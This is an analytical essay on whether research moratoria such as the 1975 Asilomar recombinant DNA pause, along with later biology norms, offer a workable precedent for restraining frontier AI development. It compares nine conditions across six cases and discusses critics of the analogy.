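Katja Grace wrote her 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. She interviewed Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who helped organise the conference, and George Church, who did not attend but joined the field around that time. She also drew on participants' published recollections and relied heavily on Sheldon Krimsky's 1982 history.

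Grace first asked whether people who prepare for dangers from AI are attempting something unusually difficult. After a conversation with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, she chose six features that made their work look unpromising:

- The problem is unfamiliar.
- Few respected scientists are worried about it.
- The prediction of harm is complicated.
- The remedies are of little use if the prediction is wrong.
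- People have few chances to learn from mistakes.
- People have to act 15 years or more before the danger arrives.

Asilomar shared most of these features, though some less strongly. The two exceptions were that many eminent biologists were worried and that they could already do the experiments in question.

Both differences have narrowed since Grace wrote in 2015, so in these respects Asilomar is now a closer comparison for AI. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that in 2023 Sam Altman and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2026 Amodei was warning about dangers 6 to 12 months away.

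She then collected eleven factors that participants or observers had credited with shaping the outcome. Three involved outside pressure: the NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants, and scientists feared lawsuits and legislation. The field was also small, and companies had little involvement at first. Four factors concerned the meetings: journalists attended, the organisers kept to scientific questions, the programme included exciting new research as well as risks, and an earlier conference on tumour viruses had already made people think about safety. The last two were the political activism of the period and *The Andromeda Strain*, a 1971 film about a deadly microbe.

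These are the factors that people said mattered, and Grace warns that her own judgments are subjective. Berg and Baltimore were also recalling their own success forty years later. Some of the factors could matter for AI, but it would be hard to show that the film changed anybody's vote.

Her account of industry shows how hard it is to tell why companies complied. She reports that they apparently always followed the guidelines, which did not bind them, and attributes this in one place to social pressure and in another to their strong incentives and larger budgets for safety. Both explanations may be right, but they have different implications for AI. If social pressure was enough, public criticism might restrain AI companies, but if companies complied only because the rules cost them little, we should expect much less compliance with a rule that delays a valuable product.

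### Nine conditions and six cases

The lists overlap, and some of their conditions are so vague that any case would meet them. The first five conditions below revise Matthan's. The other four come from the case histories.

- Agreed danger: most leading researchers publicly accept that the work could seriously harm people who did not choose the risk.
- Little money at stake: no company has earned or raised substantial sums for the work that the norm restricts.
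- Small community: everyone able to do the work could send a representative to one meeting.
- No state in the race: no government has made it a national aim to get there first.
- Pioneers hold back: the leading groups give up or postpone some of their own work before any rule requires it.
- Power to punish: a written rule lets some authority fine, prosecute or withhold money from most of those able to do the work.
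- Detectable breaches: outsiders would probably learn of a breach within a year.
- Narrow and temporary limit: most of the field's work can continue, and people have set a date to review the restriction.
- Safe way to continue: researchers can pursue much the same goal by a permitted method.

Guttinger (2017) argues in *Trust in Science* that the ban on recombinant DNA experiments succeeded because of a specific two-step strategy for containment. The length of a restriction can also decide who supports it. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of modern gene editing, told BioCentury that a moratorium on edited babies was "of indefinite length" and offered no path to responsible use. Herzog and Parson (2016), legal scholars who studied proposed moratoria on climate engineering, included the conditions for ending a moratorium in their framework for judging one.

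In the table, "from" a year means the condition was missing when the norm began, and "until" means it was met at first but no longer is. The AI column describes the situation in December 2026.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Flu viruses | Edited embryos | Mirror organisms | DNA screening | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed danger | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Little money at stake | Partly | Yes | Until 2025 | Yes | No | No |
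| Small community | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| No state in the race | In civilian work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pioneers hold back | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Power to punish | From 1975 | From 2014 | In most countries surveyed | From 2026, partly | From 2026, partly | Partly |
| Detectable breaches | In open research | Partly | Partly | Untested | Yes | Partly |
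| Narrow and temporary limit | Yes | In the 2012 pause | Narrow only | Narrow only | Narrow only | None agreed |
| Safe way to continue | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Has the norm held? | No known breach of the moratorium | The 2012 pause held | One known breach | No known breach | Unevenly | Unevenly |

#### Disputed cells in biology

Recombinant DNA scores only "partly" on money because Stanford applied for its patent during the moratorium and Eli Lilly sent people to Asilomar. It would score "yes" if only products on sale counted. The "yes" for agreed danger is also debatable because James Watson and others soon dismissed the risk, but most leading researchers thought it serious enough to act on.

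The influenza researchers paused only after finishing the disputed experiments, so their restraint was only partial. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* calls the 2014 funding pause only a "kind of" Asilomar because the government imposed it. The influenza case is therefore better evidence of what a funder can do than of what virologists will accept voluntarily.

Gene editing's pioneers were divided over a 2019 call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang joined the call and the NIH backed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019), but Jennifer Doudna did not join. None of the three is known to have been planning to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so Charpentier and Zhang gave up little by supporting the moratorium.

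People also disagree about whether the embryo norm has held. In a RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts the first edited babies as a failure of governance, partly because other researchers knew of the experiment and did not stop it. Vermeer defines a failure as a bad outcome that follows from a breach of existing controls, a standard by which almost every criminal law has failed. Stuart Russell judged the norm much more favorably by asking how many people had broken it. His question is more useful for assessing the competition objection, because the objection implies that others will follow the first person to break the norm, and as far as anyone knows nobody has.

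DNA screening gets a "yes" for detectable breaches because anyone can place a test order, as the group at MIT did, and a supplier that fails cannot hide the failure from the buyer. But somebody has to keep placing the orders, and for most of the code's history no public authority did.

#### Disputed cells for AI

Matthan would write "no" in each of the first five cells for AI. He says that most AI laboratories believe they can control the technology well enough to prevent harm, and that the community is large, multinational and divided. He adds that Hinton and Bengio urged caution, but that the people who mattered were the laboratories' founders, who were "going hell for leather".

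He is clearly right about money and states, but his other three verdicts seem too harsh as of the end of 2026. The heads of several leading companies now say in public that AI could do enormous damage, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed some of their own work. Everyone who trains the most capable models would fit in one room, although that would leave out the developers a few months behind. These successes are partial because the companies still disagree about how large the danger is, and each delay was the company's own choice.

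The EU and California can fine AI developers, but not for moving too fast, so the punishment score would be "no" for a rule about speed.

### Conditions that look necessary

A condition is necessary if no norm can last without it. A single norm that lasted without a condition shows that the condition is not necessary, so the table is better for ruling conditions out than for confirming them.

A field can accept norms even when a lot of money is at stake. Commercial DNA manufacturers have screened orders since 2009, though unevenly, and drug companies obey much stricter safety rules. But a norm probably needs penalties sooner in a commercial field. Academic biologists paused some experiments in 1974 without any threat of punishment, whereas a DNA manufacturer that screens orders can lose customers to one that does not.

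Large communities can accept binding norms too. Many fertility clinics and laboratories could in principle attempt embryo editing, and nearly all have refrained. Research on human subjects is an even larger field. After scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers abused Black men with syphilis, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the act required local boards with at least one non-scientific member to review federally funded studies on people. Scientists complained about the bureaucracy, but the research continued. Congress didn't need a few pioneers to agree to stop, because it could attach conditions to the funding.

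In a small field, outsiders may ignore what the leading scientists have agreed. Some would-be cloners of human beings, including Clonaid, a project linked to a religious sect, worked outside the scientific mainstream. Stanford Law School finds no good reason to believe they succeeded. The norm against human cloning may have survived because the work was difficult, and a norm that relies on difficulty will weaken as the work gets easier.

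The norms on recombinant DNA, influenza, mirror organisms and DNA screening all began as voluntary restraint and acquired penalties later, after a gap that ranged from about a year for recombinant DNA to 17 years for screening. The norm on embryos is perhaps an exception, because many countries already had it in law. Voluntary restraint may therefore be a reasonable way to begin with AI, but AI companies and their investors have more reason to abandon it if penalties take a long time to arrive.

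Agreement that the research is dangerous and a safe way to continue it are the best candidates for necessary conditions, because every biology case met both at least partly. Even this pattern may be a selection effect, since nobody proposes a norm for research that nobody thinks is dangerous, and such cases never get into a table like this one.

#### When states are in the race

A race between states is the only feature of AI that none of the civilian biology cases shared. The table therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a norm can survive such a race, which is the subject of steps 3 and 4 of the competition objection.

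Other precedents are mixed. In spring 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, for fear of helping Germany build a bomb, but some refused. He then proposed that journals record when each paper arrived but delay printing it, so that physicists would keep credit for their discoveries. Aidinoff and Kaiser report that this also proved difficult, partly because nobody could enforce it. Soviet physicists later noticed that American papers on fission had become scarce, concluded that their suspicions were correct, and pressed their government harder to take the matter seriously.

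Szilard's plan failed despite having several of the supposed advantages. Few people worked on fission, little commercial money was involved, and the revised plan protected researchers' careers. His failure also suggests that secret restraint can be dangerous, since a rival may take silence as a sign of progress.

However, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a binding limit on nuclear tests in 1963, in the middle of an arms race. Vermeer adds that President Kennedy expected 15 to 25 countries to have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built or acquired them, although dozens could, and one of the ten, South Africa, gave its weapons up. So binding limits are possible even during a race between states. But most of the restraint came from governments, through treaties and controls on nuclear material. If AI follows this pattern, agreements among scientists or companies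 will matter less than they did for recombinant DNA.

### What this method cannot settle

Nine yes-or-no conditions can combine in 512 ways, but the table has only five biology cases, so many different theories would fit those cases equally well. For example, all five are consistent with the theory that norms last when the work involves living cells.

Fame also affects which cases people study. Asilomar attracts attention because it seemed to work, while few people outside the history of physics remember Szilard's proposal. Grace found that the main actions around Asilomar largely achieved their immediate goals, but she acknowledges that this is perhaps what we should expect of actions chosen in hindsight for their importance.

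Matthan named his conditions after the mirror-life norm had held, and a list written after a success will always fit it. The scores in the table have a similar weakness, because the people who made these judgments knew how the older cases ended. A fairer test would set the conditions before the outcome is known. Embryo editing may provide one, because investors began funding it in 2025 while most of the other conditions stayed the same. Matthan's second condition will look less important if the norm holds for another decade, and more important if companies start pregnancies in countries with weak laws.

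Nobody can observe what would have happened without the norms. Mirror organisms were at least a decade away in 2024, so scientists would not have made one by now even with no norm against it. Parents had little need for embryo editing. The evidence is better for recombinant DNA. Other laboratories were asking for the materials to do risky experiments shortly before Berg's committee told everyone to wait, so the moratorium probably changed what some of them did.

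Recombinant DNA also turned out to be fairly safe, so no dangerous result ever tested the rules. In one of two worse scenarios that Grace considers, the risks looked the same in 1975 but were in fact severe, and the precautions would have helped somewhat. She imagines an organism that escapes about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If the organism causes only stomach aches, the precautions prevent half of the illness, but if it would destroy civilisation, they delay that by only about a month.

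In the second, the scientists themselves come to believe the danger is much greater. They could have moved many experiments into stricter categories, since they already had several levels of containment and a list of forbidden work. But they had few precautions beyond the highest level, and Grace doubts they would have shut down a large part of their field. Many wanted to continue their experiments, and some believed on principle that nobody should constrain science.

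AI companies may have to choose whether to accept a long halt after a frightening discovery. Nobody knows whether they would, and Asilomar is not evidence either way, because the biologists never had to make that choice.

### The debate over the analogy

Matthan accepts that mirror life is an admirable precedent but thinks AI policy cannot follow it. Besides the five conditions, he argues that AI is too useful to other fields. Biology lost little by giving up mirror bacteria, whereas a broad pause in frontier AI could slow biology, immunology and ecology, the fields whose researchers recognised the danger of mirror life. He allows that the comparison may hold for narrow areas, such as AI that helps to design organisms without human direction.

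Recombinant DNA weakens this argument because it was also a general research tool. Scientists saw in 1973 that it would let them study an enormous range of questions, and they responded by setting conditions on its use. A comparable AI rule could slow the training of new models while letting researchers keep using existing ones. Researchers would still lose the benefits of the newer models, but that is a weaker objection than the claim that competition makes the rule infeasible.

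Matthan supports some regulation of AI. He wants transparency after companies release their models, tests of what the models can do, and more skilled regulators. Some laws already require the first two. He argues mainly against copying a moratorium, and his argument is compatible with most of what NIH did after 1975.

Blue and Hogan object to both the original Asilomar and its imitators. In their view, the Future of Life Institute used the Asilomar name to promote concern for the distant future, keep the public out of decisions and strengthen the industry's control over its own rules. They complain that its 2017 meeting neglected the harm that automated systems already do and left out prominent critics such as Timnit Gebru. They also point out that the biologists paused first and then met to write rules, while the institute published principles in 2017 and asked for a pause only in 2023.

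Some of Asilomar's organisers came to share part of this criticism. Many of them attended a workshop 25 years after the original conferences, where participants agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinions had become polarised, assurances about containment did not satisfy the public, and commercial interests had made self-governance less credible. Berg wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists must act early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

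A defender of the analogy can reply that Blue and Hogan are discussing who should make the rules, and that a rule from an unrepresentative meeting can still bind competitors. The charge of industry control also fits the 2023 letter poorly, since its signatories asked companies to stop their most valuable work and the heads of the leading companies did not sign. But Berg's warning bears on whether rules are feasible. If he is right, the AI field missed its chance years ago for an agreement like Asilomar, and any binding rule will have to come from governments. Self-governance would then fail as a model, but governments could still use the kinds of funding conditions and local laws that made the biologists' rules binding.

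*Moratorias a la ciencia*, a column in the Spanish newspaper El Español, contrasts the scientists and the National Academy who raised the alarm in 1975 with the extremely rich executives of 2026, who warn about techniques that only their own companies understand and control. The author fears that business and geopolitics now dominate AI's development. The column also reports the economist Paul Krugman's suggestion that Musk and Altman changed their minds because Democrats looked likely to win control of at least part of Congress.

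The executives' wealth does not make them less able to stop. Berg's committee was effective partly because its members were doing the work themselves, as Amodei and Altman are. If Krugman is right, the executives also resemble the biologists who accepted limits in the hope of avoiding harsher laws. The column's better point is that outside experts on AI often have to rely on what the companies choose to publish, whereas in 1975 thousands of biologists outside Berg's circle could read the papers and judge the danger for themselves. Outside experts on AI are therefore less able to notice when somebody cheats.

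More hopeful people point out that only a few companies train the most capable models, and that all of them need large numbers of scarce chips. Vermeer gives a careful version of this view. He attributes the success of the 1970s moratorium to a small community, a narrow technical question and broad agreement about the risks. He thinks an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed without similar agreement, but suggests that governments could borrow from the control of nuclear technology instead if dangerous AI requires great resources and depends on equipment they can monitor.

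Government control of chips would make up for some of the conditions that AI lacks, since governments would not need every researcher to agree with them. Biology never had such a bottleneck, because anyone could buy the materials for the basic experiments.

Vermeer himself argues that controlling special equipment will not stop people from building dangerous models if they can eventually do so on ordinary computers. He cites the American attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption, which failed to keep it from determined users and cost US software companies business. Like encryption software, trained models are easy to copy.

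Cooperation can also be hard when there are few competitors. Askell and colleagues note that it becomes harder when the leaders are close together, because each has more to gain by breaking an agreement. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scarce chips would help governments enforce an agreement once they had made one, but the United States now uses that scarcity mainly to stay ahead of China, which gives Beijing a reason to distrust any agreement that depends on chip scarcity.
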